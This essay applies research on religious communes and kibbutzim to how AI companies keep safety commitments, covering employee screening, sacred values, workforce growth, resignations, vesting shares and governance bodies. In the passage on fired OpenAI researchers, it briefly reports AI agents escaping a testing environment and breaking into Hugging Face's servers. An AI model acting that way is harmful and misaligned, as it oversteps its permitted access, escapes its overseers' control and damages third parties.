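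In a 1972 book, Kanter found that communes with stronger commitment mechanisms were more likely to last at least 25 years. The sociologist John Hall re-examined the data in 1988 and, as Rubin and colleagues recount, found that commitment could come from a shared ethnic background or from a shared belief in otherworldly powers, to which members directed their rituals. Villagers who emigrated together may have trusted one another long before they had written rules, in which case strict rules would partly result from solidarity rather than cause it. Another critic, Andelson, objected that Kanter had only compared communes that lasted 25 years with those that didn't, without testing whether communes with more mechanisms lasted longer.

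### Telling the explanations apart

The fact that strict groups last longer fits all of these explanations, but other kinds of evidence could separate them.

| What the sacrifice might do | Whose behaviour it changes | What would support this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Screen out free-riders | Nobody's, but different people join | The benefit disappears when people can't choose their group |
| Make outside activities costlier | Members', while the rule applies | The benefit appears even in randomly assigned groups, and fades when the group drops the rule |
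| Convince people who watch | Onlookers' | The benefit disappears when members make the sacrifice in secret |
| Bind people who have invested | Those who have already paid | Members who lose faith stay, but leave if they can get their investment back |

Communes seldom provide such clean tests, because one rule can have several effects. Handing over a farm may deter the half-hearted, leave a recruit with no money to spend elsewhere, impress the neighbours and make leaving expensive. Children born into a commune offer a partial test, since no entry requirement screened them. If strict rules worked only by screening, they should lose much of their effect in the second generation, as they seem to have done at Oneida. But the Hutterites keep nearly all their children, so something other than screening at entry must hold them.

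### What AI employees give up by joining

Applying the screening condition to an AI company means comparing a job there with the candidate's best alternative. Leading AI companies now offer high pay and prestige, which someone indifferent to safety can enjoy as much as anyone else. A company with no track record had less to offer, so joining it was probably a better sign of commitment.

Suppose a job at an unknown lab is 4 points worse in pay and security than a candidate's best alternative. A candidate who values working on the lab's safety mission at 6 points gains 2 points by taking the job. A careerist, who places no value on the mission, turns it down. A few years later the lab is famous, and the same job is 5 points better than the alternative. The committed candidate would now gain 11 points and the careerist 5, so both apply. To screen out the careerist again, the lab would have to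 require a sacrifice that is a loss of more than 5 points for the careerist and less than 11 for the committed candidate.

Even the early sacrifice may have screened for motives other than concern for safety. Some people join a start-up for the chance that its shares will make them rich. Others may have come because they expected powerful AI before most people did and wanted to help build it.

The pay an employee sacrifices by joining is the gap between the offer they took and the best one they refused. An engineer who accepts $500,000 a year after turning down $1 million sacrifices $500,000 a year despite the high salary, while one who accepts $200,000 with no better offer gives up no pay. Companies and employees rarely publish refused offers, so public salaries are weak evidence of how strongly joining screens members.

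A pledge to donate shares comes closer to meeting the condition, because it is a smaller sacrifice for someone who always meant to give the money away than for someone who came to get rich. But a voluntary pledge is evidence only about the people who make it, and if they can withdraw it, it commits them to little. Generosity is also not quite the trait in question, since a person can care deeply about global poverty and very little about testing models.

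Giving up publication may even screen out the wrong people. A researcher who thinks that everyone should have access to safety findings loses a lot by working in secret, while an engineer who never planned to publish loses nothing. Harm to outside reputation can have the same effect. In Iannaccone's account, stigma helps a group by making outside life less rewarding for its members. But some of the people most worried about AI disapprove of anyone who helps to build it, and their opinion probably matters most to recruits who share the worry. Suppose the job is worth 10 points to both a committed recruit and a careerist, and each unit of disapproval subtracts 3 points for the committed recruit and 1 for the careerist. A moderate amount of criticism would then drive away the committed and leave the careerists, the reverse of the original example.

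Once people have joined, the shares they would forfeit by leaving have much the same effect as the farmer's land, and may hold disillusioned employees as firmly as committed ones. Henrich's argument is more encouraging for a company whose jobs have become too attractive to screen out uncommitted applicants. New employees who see senior staff accept a delay or lost revenue when a safety test is unfinished may learn to take the company's promise seriously, even if they gave up nothing to join.

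## Why sacredness may matter more than cost

Secular groups can use hardship to create loyalty, as fraternities do with hell weeks and armies do with boot camp. Yet in the nineteenth-century records, greater demands on members were associated with longer survival only in religious communes. Sosis and Alcorta, in *Signaling, Solidarity, and the Sacred*, discuss hell weeks and boot camps and doubt that secular ordeals produce lasting trust. Boot camp ends within weeks and armies can jail deserters, whereas communes had to persuade members, most of whom could leave, to do without meat, jewellery or marriage for years.

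The main explanations for this difference between religious and secular communes all concern what members thought the sacrifice was for.

### Beliefs that experience can't refute

Sosis and Bressler took their answer from Rappaport. In *On the Evolution of Morality and Religion* (1994), Rappaport describes sanctity as the unquestionable status that a congregation gives to statements nobody could verify or falsify, such as "There is no god but God". In his account, this status then spreads to more ordinary statements that depend on them, including oaths, claims of a ruler's right to govern and rules against lying.

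People create this status through ritual. Someone who takes part in a fixed ceremony publicly accepts what it stands for and takes on an obligation, even if they privately don't believe in it. Rappaport points out that this acceptance need not demand much of them. Nobody can fake it, because taking part is the acceptance, much as saying "I promise" is promising. If that is right, a ritual can bind people even when it demands little, and a demanding rule may fail to bind them, contrary to what the costly-signal argument predicts.

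A member of a religious commune who asks why nobody drinks coffee may be told that God forbids it, which members can't test. A secular commune has to offer a reason, perhaps that coffee is unhealthy or a waste of money, and members can check whether it is true.

The Harmony Society, the celibate German sect, built the town of New Harmony, Indiana, and sold it in 1825 to the industrialist Robert Owen, who believed that good surroundings would make people cooperative. Owen's followers had those surroundings but quarrelled, and their commune broke up within about two years. The Harmonists, who were waiting for Christ to return, moved to Pennsylvania and lasted until 1905. Owen's followers could see that his prediction had failed, but the Harmonists could keep waiting for theirs to come true. The comparison is loose, though, because the Harmonists had already lived together for two decades and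 many of Owen's recruits were strangers.

Sosis and Bressler brought in Rappaport's theory after they had their result, but did not test it. They recorded whether each commune was religious, a crude stand-in for whether experience could refute its beliefs. Some religious beliefs are easy to check. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on October 22, 1844. Many gave up when nothing happened, but others made the belief untestable by deciding that the date had marked an event in heaven, and some of them later founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church. A socialist can also protect a belief from refutation by blaming a failed commune on its members, so the line between religious and secular beliefs is less sharp than the theory requires.

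The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Sims Bainbridge offered another answer. Religious groups can promise rewards in the next life, so members who see little return on their sacrifices have no reason to conclude that the group has cheated them. A secular commune has to provide its rewards in this life, usually within a few years. Religious doctrine can also settle who has authority. Members who believe that God chose their leader have less to argue about than people who must keep deciding who is in charge.

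Deferred rewards and settled authority would help a religious commune however many requirements it had, so they don't explain why each additional requirement helped. That pattern would make more sense if believers expected heaven to repay each sacrifice, because an extra rule would then screen out free-riders, who expect no such repayment. But this explanation also came after the evidence, and there are no records of what members of the 83 communes expected from the afterlife.

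### Prayer and cooperation on the kibbutz

Existing communes allow a more direct test. Kibbutzim are Israeli communal settlements whose members traditionally shared all income equally, though many no longer do. Sixteen of the roughly 270 kibbutzim belonged to the Religious Kibbutz Federation, whose members are Modern Orthodox Jews. Members of secular kibbutzim tend to be hostile to religion.

Ruffle and Sosis had 558 members of 18 religious and secular kibbutzim play a game for real money between January and May 2000 (*Does It Pay To Pray?*, 2003). They chose secular kibbutzim similar to the religious ones in size, age, economic success and how far they had moved towards private consumption. Experimenters visited two members of the same kibbutz at the same time, each at home, and neither learned who the other was. The two shared an envelope holding 100 shekels, about $25, and each decided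 how much to take. If they took more than 100 between them, both got nothing. Otherwise they kept what they took, and the experimenters increased the remainder by half and split it equally between them.

If one player takes 20 shekels and the other takes 60, the remaining 20 becomes 30, which they split equally, so they end up with 35 and 75. Leaving an extra shekel in the envelope costs a player a quarter of a shekel and gives the partner three-quarters, so how little someone takes is a fair measure of how much they cooperate.

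| Group | Players | Average taken (shekels) |
|---|---|---|
| Religious men who attended synagogue daily | 68 | 27.2 |
| Religious men who attended less often | 34 | 33.1 |
| Religious women | 108 | 33.7 |
| Secular men | 170 | 30.1 |
| Secular women | 172 | 30.5 |

Religious members as a whole took no less than secular members. The average across men and women was about 31.8 shekels for religious members and about 30.3 for secular members. City residents who played the same game in an earlier experiment took 35.6.

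Ruffle and Sosis nevertheless conclude, after adjusting for other differences between players, that religious men were the most cooperative group. With the adjustment, men who prayed daily took about 10 shekels less than secular members, compared with about 3 in the raw averages. The adjustment may exaggerate the gap. Among secular members only, those who often ate in the communal dining hall took less, as did those who worked outside the kibbutz. If the regression estimates separate effects for these two factors on secular kibbutzim, the 10-shekel gap is between religious men and the secular members who did neither, who took the most.

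The difference among the religious men is easier to trust. Those who prayed daily took 5.9 shekels (about $1.50) less than those who didn't. Even here, prayer may not be the cause. Men on a religious kibbutz have a duty to attend, so those who stay away may be less dutiful in general, and Ruffle and Sosis accept that men who were already cooperative might attend more often. Women have no such duty, and those who attended at least weekly were no more cooperative than women who attended less often. That fits the idea that attendance is a signal only where the community expects it.

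Sosis and Ruffle (2004), in *Ideology, Religion, and the Evolution of Cooperation*, suggest that sanctified rituals work by making members internalize the group's ideology. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of the time the rituals take. According to Sosis and Alcorta, communal prayer three times a day takes a total of 1.5 to 2 hours daily, or roughly 45 to 60 hours a month. Secular members went to about two communal events a month, and how often they went had no relation to how they played in the experiment. No secular kibbutz had a ritual nearly as demanding, so the effect of such a ritual is unknown.

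The best evidence that sacredness isn't necessary comes from the secular members who worked outside the kibbutz. They were typically professionals who earned well above the Israeli average, handed over their salaries and received the same share as every other member. After adjustment, they took about 6 shekels less than other players. Their sacrifice was large, ongoing and entirely secular, and many could have earned more by leaving. They may have stayed because they were already committed, but screening would predict that.

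### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

Rappaport's theory concerns beliefs that a whole congregation treats as beyond question. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied how people react when someone puts a price on a thing they hold sacred, which is closer to everyday decisions. He calls this kind of pricing a taboo trade-off. A choice between two sacred values, such as one child's life and another's, is a tragic trade-off.

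In experiments published in 2000, Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator deciding whether a five-year-old boy should have a liver transplant. In one version, the operation would cost $1 million that the hospital could spend on other things. In another, an equally sick boy needed the only available liver. Participants thought worse of an administrator who deliberated for a long time over the money, even if the boy got the transplant. They thought that considering such an exchange at length was itself wrong. But they thought better of an administrator who took a long time to choose between the two boys.

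The two versions are more similar than they seem, because the hospital might have spent the million on better equipment and more talented doctors, which would also save patients. So whether a trade-off seems taboo or tragic depends partly on how it is described. Tetlock's group also found that many opponents of a market in human organs became less opposed when asked to suppose that it was the only way to save certain lives and that the poor would be protected.

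If organizations work the same way, a sacred value should protect a commitment well against an open offer of money, but much less against someone who shares the value and argues that serving it requires breaking the commitment.

### Whether safety is sacred in AI companies

Safety is sacred in an AI company, by Tetlock's standard, if people there refuse to trade it for any amount of revenue and get angry when someone suggests doing so. Outsiders rarely see the conversations where such trades are proposed. Most of what journalists and former employees have published about what people inside AI labs believe concerns Anthropic, which makes it hard to compare companies.

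Olson, in *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety*, writes that safety has become a kind of ideology at the company, with chief executive Dario Amodei as "high priest and visionary". Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post account of Amodei leading through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks to the whole staff. Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, remembers a recruiter asking about pledging two-thirds of the offered shares to charity, as all the co-founders reportedly had. Vendrov, who held a junior job there from late 2022, warns that these are one person's memories of emotionally intense moments.

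These accounts suggest strong shared belief, which is weaker than a refusal to trade. The talks also differ from ritual in Rappaport's sense, because their content changes and employees don't take on any particular obligation by listening. Belief may be uneven too. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) distinguishes true believers and effective altruists, who try to do good by calculating what helps most, from staff looking forward to the company's stock market listing. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

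Suppose, though, that the believers are right that they would never sell safety for money. Their mission might be to bring humanity safely through the arrival of powerful AI. That mission is almost as hard to refute as a religious doctrine, because if no catastrophe happens, the company can credit its precautions while a sceptic says there was never any danger. But a promise to pause at a certain threshold rests on claims that people can dispute, such as that the test measures real danger or that rivals won't carry on. So the company can revise everything meant to serve the mission while still holding the mission itself sacred.

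Religions have the same split. Rappaport's *Ritual and Religion in the Making of Humanity* sets out a hierarchy with unassailable postulates at the top and changeable rules lower down. In 1966 the Catholic Church allowed bishops to relax the ban on eating meat on Fridays without altering a word of the creed. AI companies, however, have a ready argument for changing a safety rule at the moment it becomes expensive:

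1. The company will not trade safety for money.
2. Pausing would cost it money, so giving up a pause for that reason would be a taboo trade-off.
3. But the company can make AI safer only if it stays at the frontier, where it can study the strongest models and influence rivals and governments.
4. Staying at the frontier takes revenue, computing power and talented staff, all of which a pause would put at risk.
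5. A pause would therefore cost safety too, and the choice is between safety now and safety later.

By the last step, the trade-off has become tragic. Even if everyone is sincere, an employee who would have resigned over the second step may accept the fifth with regret and respect the leaders for agonizing over it.

OpenAI's 2018 charter already contained the third step, that the company had to be at the cutting edge of AI to address its effects on society. According to *Two Anthropics*, the argument at Anthropic, which has since dropped its pause commitment, has been that safety-focused labs have to be at the frontier and that their example will draw rivals into a "race to the top". In this account, the first claim has held up well, but the second increasingly conflicts with what the company has become, worth $380 billion by February 2026. If rivals don't follow a careful company's example,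 being at the frontier does less for safety, so there is less benefit to weigh against the risk of going ahead.

The argument may still be correct, depending on quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose releasing a model now adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, and delaying it makes the company 10 percentage points less likely to stay at the frontier. If having the company there lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 5 points, delaying adds only half a point of risk, so the company should delay. If having it there lowers the chance by 20 points, delaying adds 2 points, so the company should release. The people making these estimates usually own shares in the company, which very likely affects some of their estimates.

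Every frontier company can defend its presence by saying it is more careful than the rivals who would take its place, but at most one of them can be right. The same argument applies to every later release, so a company that accepts it once has not made an exception.

Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety makes it feel free to favour its business aggressively. This fits Tetlock's findings, since people who are sure they would never sell out may scrutinise a profitable decision less. But the company would behave the same way if the belief were shallow and commercial pressure drove its decisions. One test would be to propose the same weakening of a safeguard to staff twice, justified once by revenue and once by the mission. Staff who hold safety sacred should reject the first proposal but take the second seriously, while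 for other staff the justification should make little difference. Public statements can't settle this, because a company has an incentive to explain its decisions in terms of safety either way.

### The case for leaving rules open to revision

Companies wrote their first safety thresholds when nobody knew much about testing for dangerous abilities. If a test turns out to measure the wrong thing, a company that treats it as sacred will keep running it, and may hold back harmless models while releasing dangerous ones. The Harmonists similarly kept to celibacy even as their numbers fell.

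Sacred rules can also protect the people who interpret them from criticism. Rappaport acknowledged that oppressors have long used religion for their own ends, and called its truths "diabolical" when believers are promised heaven but get oppression. The danger in a company is milder, but doubting a decision can come to look like doubting the mission. An engineer who thinks a model is unsafe may then hesitate to say so if the leaders have already decided that releasing it serves safety. The engineer would be better off in a company where safety is an ordinary engineering matter and people argue about it freely.

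These are good objections to treating a particular threshold as sacred, but they apply less to the procedure for changing it. A company could promise that any new threshold will apply only to models it hasn't started training, and that someone with nothing to gain from a release must agree to the change. It could still correct a bad test, but it couldn't rewrite the standard in the week a model fails. Leaders might use the frontier argument against the procedure too, but they would then have to break a rule openly, and an employee who objected could point to the rule without first proving that the leaders had misjudged the mission.

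## Who joins, who stays and who leaves

A procedure for changing safety rules protects a commitment only while someone in the company will object when leaders violate the procedure. Those people can resign, and the company may replace them with people who care less, so the commitment could weaken even if no one's views change.

Kibbutzim offer unusually good records of who joins and leaves a group founded on a demanding principle. Nearly all of them shared income equally until the late 1990s, which gave people with good prospects elsewhere a reason to leave and people with poor prospects a reason to join.

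### Selection on the kibbutz

To find out whether people acted on those reasons, the economist Ran Abramitzky (2004), in *Brain Drain and Adverse Selection*, followed individuals between the Israeli censuses of 1983 and 1995. A fifth of households filled in a long questionnaire in each census, and government statisticians linked the answers of people who had filled it in both times, about 4% of the population. Of 1,655 kibbutz members with usable records, 397 had left by 1995. At least a high school diploma was held by 54% of those who left and 48% of those who stayed. Only 13% of those who left had worked in low-skilled jobs, compared with 23% of those who stayed.

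These percentages imply that roughly 26% of members with a diploma left, compared with 22% of those without one. A regression in a later paper, *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2007), puts the gap at 9.8 percentage points. Even so, most educated members stayed. Researchers who had earlier followed one high school class for seven years found no difference in talent between those who left and those who stayed, but a single class is probably too small to show a difference of this size.

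Selection also affected who joined kibbutzim. *Testing Self-Selection in Migration* (Abramitzky, 2008) found that people who moved to a kibbutz had earned less beforehand than people who didn't. The pattern was substantially different among people who moved to other rural places, so it probably reflects the kibbutz's equal sharing and not just the kind of people who like the countryside.

Kibbutzim knew about the problem and screened applicants, often with long trial periods. But officials paid little attention to applicants' previous wages and couldn't see some of their wealth, such as the size of their apartments. Less able applicants seem to have got in by looking acceptable on what officials did check. An AI company faces a harder version of this problem. It can test whether an applicant writes good code, but it has to take most of what they say about safety on trust.

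The kibbutz results show that people respond to what an organization offers them compared with their alternatives, even when its founders built it on an ideal. That applies to AI companies too, but it doesn't imply that they will lose their best engineers, whom they can pay far more than the average.

### What a debt crisis did to equal sharing

Abramitzky's other evidence comes from a debt crisis that hurt some kibbutzim more than others, largely by accident of when they had borrowed. Kibbutzim had borrowed heavily to enlarge apartments, dining halls and swimming pools, and high inflation, which reached 400% in 1984, made the loans easy to repay. In 1985 the government linked loans to the cost of living and set high interest rates. The kibbutz movements then owed more than $5 billion. Kibbutzim had also guaranteed one another's debts, but an official board later ended these guarantees, so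 each had to live on its own wealth.

The crisis was a natural experiment because it changed each kibbutz's wealth for reasons that had little to do with how strongly its members believed in equality. The experiment was imperfect because some kibbutzim had expanded their factories too far, and poor managers might have driven members away as well as lost money.

Abramitzky uses a simple model to explain why wealth should matter. Suppose half the members could earn 10 outside and the other half 6. If they pool their earnings, each gets 8. If the common property is worth another 3 per member, everyone gets 11, and the higher earners do better by staying. Now suppose the crisis cuts the property to 1 per member. Everyone would get 9, so the higher earners leave to earn 10. The others are left with 8, the 6 they earn plus 2 from property now shared among half as many people.

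The kibbutz could instead pay its able members 10 and the others 8. Everyone would then stay, and the less able would be no worse off than if the able had left. At this level of wealth, if the kibbutz insists on equality, its most productive members leave and the others are no better off.

By 2003, only 39 of the 268 kibbutzim remained completely egalitarian, though just three had abandoned equality altogether. In the 2007 analysis, a one-standard-deviation increase in wealth raised the chance that a kibbutz still shared income equally from about 14% to 26%. Earlier, when all kibbutzim still shared equally, the richer ones had also lost fewer members.

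Kibbutzim with older members moved further away from equality, even though older people had reasons to defend it. They no longer earned much and had often grown up with stronger socialist beliefs. Abramitzky suggests that older members depended on younger ones for support and needed them to stay. An AI company might similarly relax a safety rule because its best researchers would otherwise join a rival that lets them work faster.

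### What ideology could and couldn't do

Ideology had some effect on whether kibbutzim kept full equality. Belonging to the more socialist of the two main kibbutz movements raised the chance of keeping it from 13.5% to 23%. But the share of members voting for socialist parties did not predict how many people left. Wealth alone explained 14% of the variation in equality, ideology alone 6%, and the two together 17%. In the 2007 draft, Abramitzky concluded that economic forces dominated. In the abstract of the final version, Abramitzky (2008) says that ideology supports equality, but no longer ranks it below wealth.

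The more cautious wording seems right, because a vote for a socialist party is a crude measure of what someone would give up for equality, and crude measures tend to understate a cause's effect. The finding about leavers rests on voting alone, because the two movements recorded departures differently and could not be usefully compared. But it agrees with a 1996 study of members' decisions, which found no sign that less ideological members were more inclined to leave.

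The study excluded the sixteen religious kibbutzim. Many of them still shared income equally, but this could be due to either their sacred values or their solvency alone, since they had also escaped the financial crisis.

Belief also weakened between generations. Stanford Magazine's *Puzzling Over the Kibbutz Conundrum* (2012) reports that people born on a kibbutz had less ideological zeal than the founders, so practical considerations counted for more. As at Oneida, the children were born into a life that the founders had chosen. The nearest equivalent at an AI company is someone who joined after it became rich and famous.

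### How growth dilutes commitment

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed that the people in an organization largely determine what it is like, through a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition. Organizations attract people who like what they appear to stand for. They select applicants who seem to fit, and recruits who turn out not to fit tend to leave. Over time the staff become more alike, and founders can influence an organization long after they have gone because they hired the people who went on to hire later staff.

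The evidence for the first step is thin. *Do People Make the Place?* describes an experiment in which people received job offers from two organizations and accepted one. Those who chose one organization differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but not in any other need measured. The paper counts this as weak support. However, the experiment measured psychological needs rather than moral convictions, and people may sort themselves more sharply when an employer's purpose is as controversial as building powerful AI.

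Schneider's cycle makes staff more alike in whatever currently attracts them, which is not necessarily what the founders cared about. A company known mainly for caution will attract cautious people, but if it becomes better known for its pay and products, the cycle will start to favour people who came for those.

Fast growth can change a workforce's values even if nobody leaves. Suppose a company starts with 100 people, of whom 90 would give up a lot to keep its safety commitments. It doubles in size every year, and 40% of its recruits are equally committed. After one year it has 130 committed people out of 200, or 65%. Each further doubling halves the gap between the company's committed share and the recruits' 40%.

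Now suppose that a fifth of the committed staff resign in protest each year and the company still hires enough people to double in size. The last row of the table shows the same resignations in a company that replaces those who leave but doesn't grow.

| Share of staff who are committed | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles, nobody leaves | 90% | 65% | 53% | 46% |
| Doubles, a fifth of the committed resign each year | 90% | 60% | 46% | 40% |
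| No growth, a fifth of the committed resign each year | 90% | 79% | 70% | 61% |

With the resignations, committed people are a minority after two years instead of three. But in this example growth lowers their share of the staff more than the resignations do, and it does so without any protest for journalists to report. OpenAI and Anthropic each had at most a few hundred employees at the start of 2023 and now have thousands, so both have doubled in size several times.

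The average can mislead, however. In the first row, the original 90 make up only 11% of the staff by year three, but they may have far more than 11% of the influence if they still run the company and decide whom to hire. Recruits can also change their minds. If a quarter of the uncommitted ones adopted the commitment soon after arriving, perhaps because they saw senior staff make sacrifices for it, the share in year three would be 59% instead of 46%. Companies don't publish anything that would let outsiders estimate these rates.

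### Leaving or speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in an organization that is getting worse can leave (exit) or try to change it from inside (voice). Loyalty delays exit and gives voice time to work. Hirschman worried that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. When a public school declines, for example, the most demanding parents may move their children elsewhere, and the school loses the people who would have complained most effectively.

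A group of researchers, including Dario Amodei, left OpenAI after disagreements with its leaders and founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they would put safety first. Anthropic began with a concentration of committed people who would have been hard to recruit one at a time, and OpenAI lost them as internal critics. Such departures move commitment between companies without adding any, and can leave the public worse off if the company that loses its critics goes on to build the more dangerous models.

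Quitting also puts little pressure on an organization when somebody else will take the job. A threat to quit can be much more effective, particularly when many employees make it together. In 2023, such a threat by OpenAI's employees helped restore Sam Altman as chief executive. That episode also shows that employees don't always side with the people charged with guarding the mission, who in this case were the board.

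In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Signing is a form of voice, and it is safer to do with so many others than to object alone. But the request would apply to rivals as well. Someone could sign and still oppose a pause by their own employer if nobody else paused, so the letter doesn't show how many signers would support a costly promise made by one company.

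Employees who raise concerns can also be dismissed. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reported both sides' accounts for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust, said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denied that the firings concerned safety or speaking out. The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety.

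Korbak reported being told that the reason was how they had communicated with METR, an independent non-profit evaluator. OpenAI had brought in METR after a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development hub. Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working on OpenAI's commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI and, according to the researchers' letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

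Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while pursuing a real safety concern, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people whose concerns are inconvenient. It would help to know what the three shared and what happened to employees who shared similar material for other reasons, but OpenAI gave no further details.

Three dismissals barely change the average commitment in a company with thousands of employees, but they could have a much larger effect on the people who remain. The researchers said they feared that what OpenAI had told people about the firings had already discouraged open disagreement. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because colleagues who can't see the evidence have to guess what is safe to say.

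### What a resignation tells outsiders

When someone resigns from a safety team, the company may lose some of its commitment to safety with them. The resignation may also be a signal, if the person leaves partly to warn outsiders about something hidden from public view. Or it may be ordinary turnover, since safety researchers also relocate, lose interest in the work or accept better offers.

Jan Leike, who had jointly led an OpenAI team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike also said the team had struggled to get computing power. The other leader, Ilya Sutskever, left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Other safety staff left during the year. OpenAI lost people who cared about safety, but Leike was describing a decline that began while they were still there. Their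 departures may have made an existing problem worse without having caused it.

Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 is harder to interpret. Sharma, who led research on safeguards, wrote in a public letter about how hard it is to let values govern actions, and about pressure within the organization to set aside what matters most. The letter named no broken promise, so it might describe a serious loss of commitment at Anthropic or the discomfort a conscientious person would feel at any fast-growing company. Outsiders should take it seriously as testimony, but they can check less of it than they could of Leike's complaint.

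Turnover figures help show when departures are unusual. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people left at a steady rate, Anthropic was losing about 11% of recent recruits a year and OpenAI about 18%. At those rates, a safety team of 50 would lose about five people a year at Anthropic and nine at OpenAI, even without a dispute over safety. Seven departures in a year would be unremarkable at either company, but twenty-five would need explaining.

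These rates cover all kinds of staff, are now more than a year old, and give little evidence of why people stayed. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way round. That could equally reflect a preference for Anthropic's values or for a smaller company with faster-growing shares.

What people give up by leaving is evidence of their reasons. A resignation is stronger evidence of principle if it means forfeiting valuable shares and taking a lower-paid job, and weaker if a rival has offered more money. A move to another AI company can still be principled, but outsiders have less reason to assume so.

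### Shares that hold people in place

Kibbutz members who left forfeited their part of the common property. As Abramitzky puts it in Stanford Magazine, "you can take your brain with you, but you can't take your house". Vesting shares have a similar effect at AI companies. Employees come to own them in stages, usually over several years, and lose the rest if they leave.

Suppose an engineer receives shares worth $4 million that vest evenly over four years. If the company's value quadruples in the first year, an engineer who resigns at the end of it forfeits unvested shares worth $12 million. A rival can offset much of that loss with shares of its own, but a university, a government agency or a non-profit that evaluates AI models cannot. Unvested shares therefore discourage people from moving to the places where they would be most independent, and do less to stop them from joining a competitor.

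On the kibbutz, lock-in helped to preserve the commitment because equal sharing depended on productive members staying and working, even if some no longer cared about socialism, whereas a safety commitment depends on people who will object when the company is about to break it. A company can have high retention and still have fewer people likely to speak up, because an employee who has lost faith but has $12 million at stake may stay and keep quiet, particularly if objecting could delay a release and lower the value of the shares.

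Lock-in could have the opposite effect on someone who still cares. If leaving is too expensive, complaining may be the best option left, and Hirschman thought that voice depends on members who don't leave at the first disappointment. But managers know roughly how much money an employee would lose by resigning, so a threat to resign is less convincing when that amount is large.

Employees own their vested shares, unlike a kibbutz member's stake in communal property, and can eventually sell them. A stock market listing lets many do so at about the same time. Some who had stayed for the money are then likely to leave, as are some believers who can now afford to work on safety elsewhere. A departure after a listing is therefore not necessarily a protest, nor does staying prove devotion to the mission.

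OpenAI's old exit terms went further than ordinary vesting, because departing employees could lose shares that had already vested if they refused to sign an agreement that included a promise not to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in 2024, refused, expecting to give up most of his family's wealth. After the terms became public that May, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the provision should never have been in its documents. The company dropped the provision and released most former employees from their promises not to disparage it.

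Such terms make leaving more expensive for anyone who wants to speak freely. They also make former employees' silence almost useless as evidence, because satisfied people and people protecting their shares both stay quiet. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024, it said it was removing them and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. OpenAI's terms were more severe because they threatened pay that people had already earned, but at both companies the terms lasted until outsiders started asking about them.

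Employees can try to protect themselves from lock-in. One person who joined Anthropic in 2021 has described writing down in advance what would make them resign, including a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and resolving not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay. This is sensible because people judge a future temptation more clearly before they own the shares. But critics have pointed out that the company can revise the policy without violating it, so an employee waiting for a violation could stay even after the company has dropped its original promise.

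## Who has the power to enforce the mission

An employee who objects to a broken promise can complain or resign, but can't overrule the chief executive. A company that wants someone to have that power can create a mission guardian, a person or body able to put the company's mission ahead of its investors' returns. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done so, in different ways. How much a guardian protects a commitment depends on what it can do and when, who could take away its power, and what the guardian would lose by using that power.

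### What the law asks of directors

Both companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs). In *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* (July 2026), a Delaware court explained that directors of an ordinary company must aim only to increase stockholders' wealth, while directors of a PBC must also weigh other people's interests (cited in Gadinis, 2026).

When Elon Musk offered to buy Twitter in 2022, its directors might have thought he was the wrong person to run it, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing would have breached their duty, Gadinis told Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) could have refused. The duty of PBC directors therefore protects those who want to turn down money for the sake of the mission, but it doesn't make the others do so.

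Anthropic's stock market listing on November 19, 2026 made it much easier for stockholders to sue to enforce the duty, because the minimum holding fell from 2% of the shares to $2 million worth. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 for the next day, which makes the company worth roughly $1.5 trillion and a 2% stake about $30 billion. A safety charity with a rich donor could now buy enough shares to sue, but it would probably lose because the law gives directors so much discretion.

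A company can also change its purpose. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 charter referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later versions replaced with humanity's long-term benefit. Both wordings are so broad that the change probably made little practical difference. Dropping PBC status matters more. Since 2020, Delaware has let a company do this by an ordinary majority vote once its board proposes it. Musk's xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, but CNBC later reported that it had given up that status by May 2024.

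### Anthropic's trust

In 2023 Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trust was meant to help directors balance profit and public benefit when their decisions could have consequences far beyond the company. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which earns it no money but lets it elect directors. The number of directors it could elect would rise gradually, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by Anthropic's outside lawyers in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

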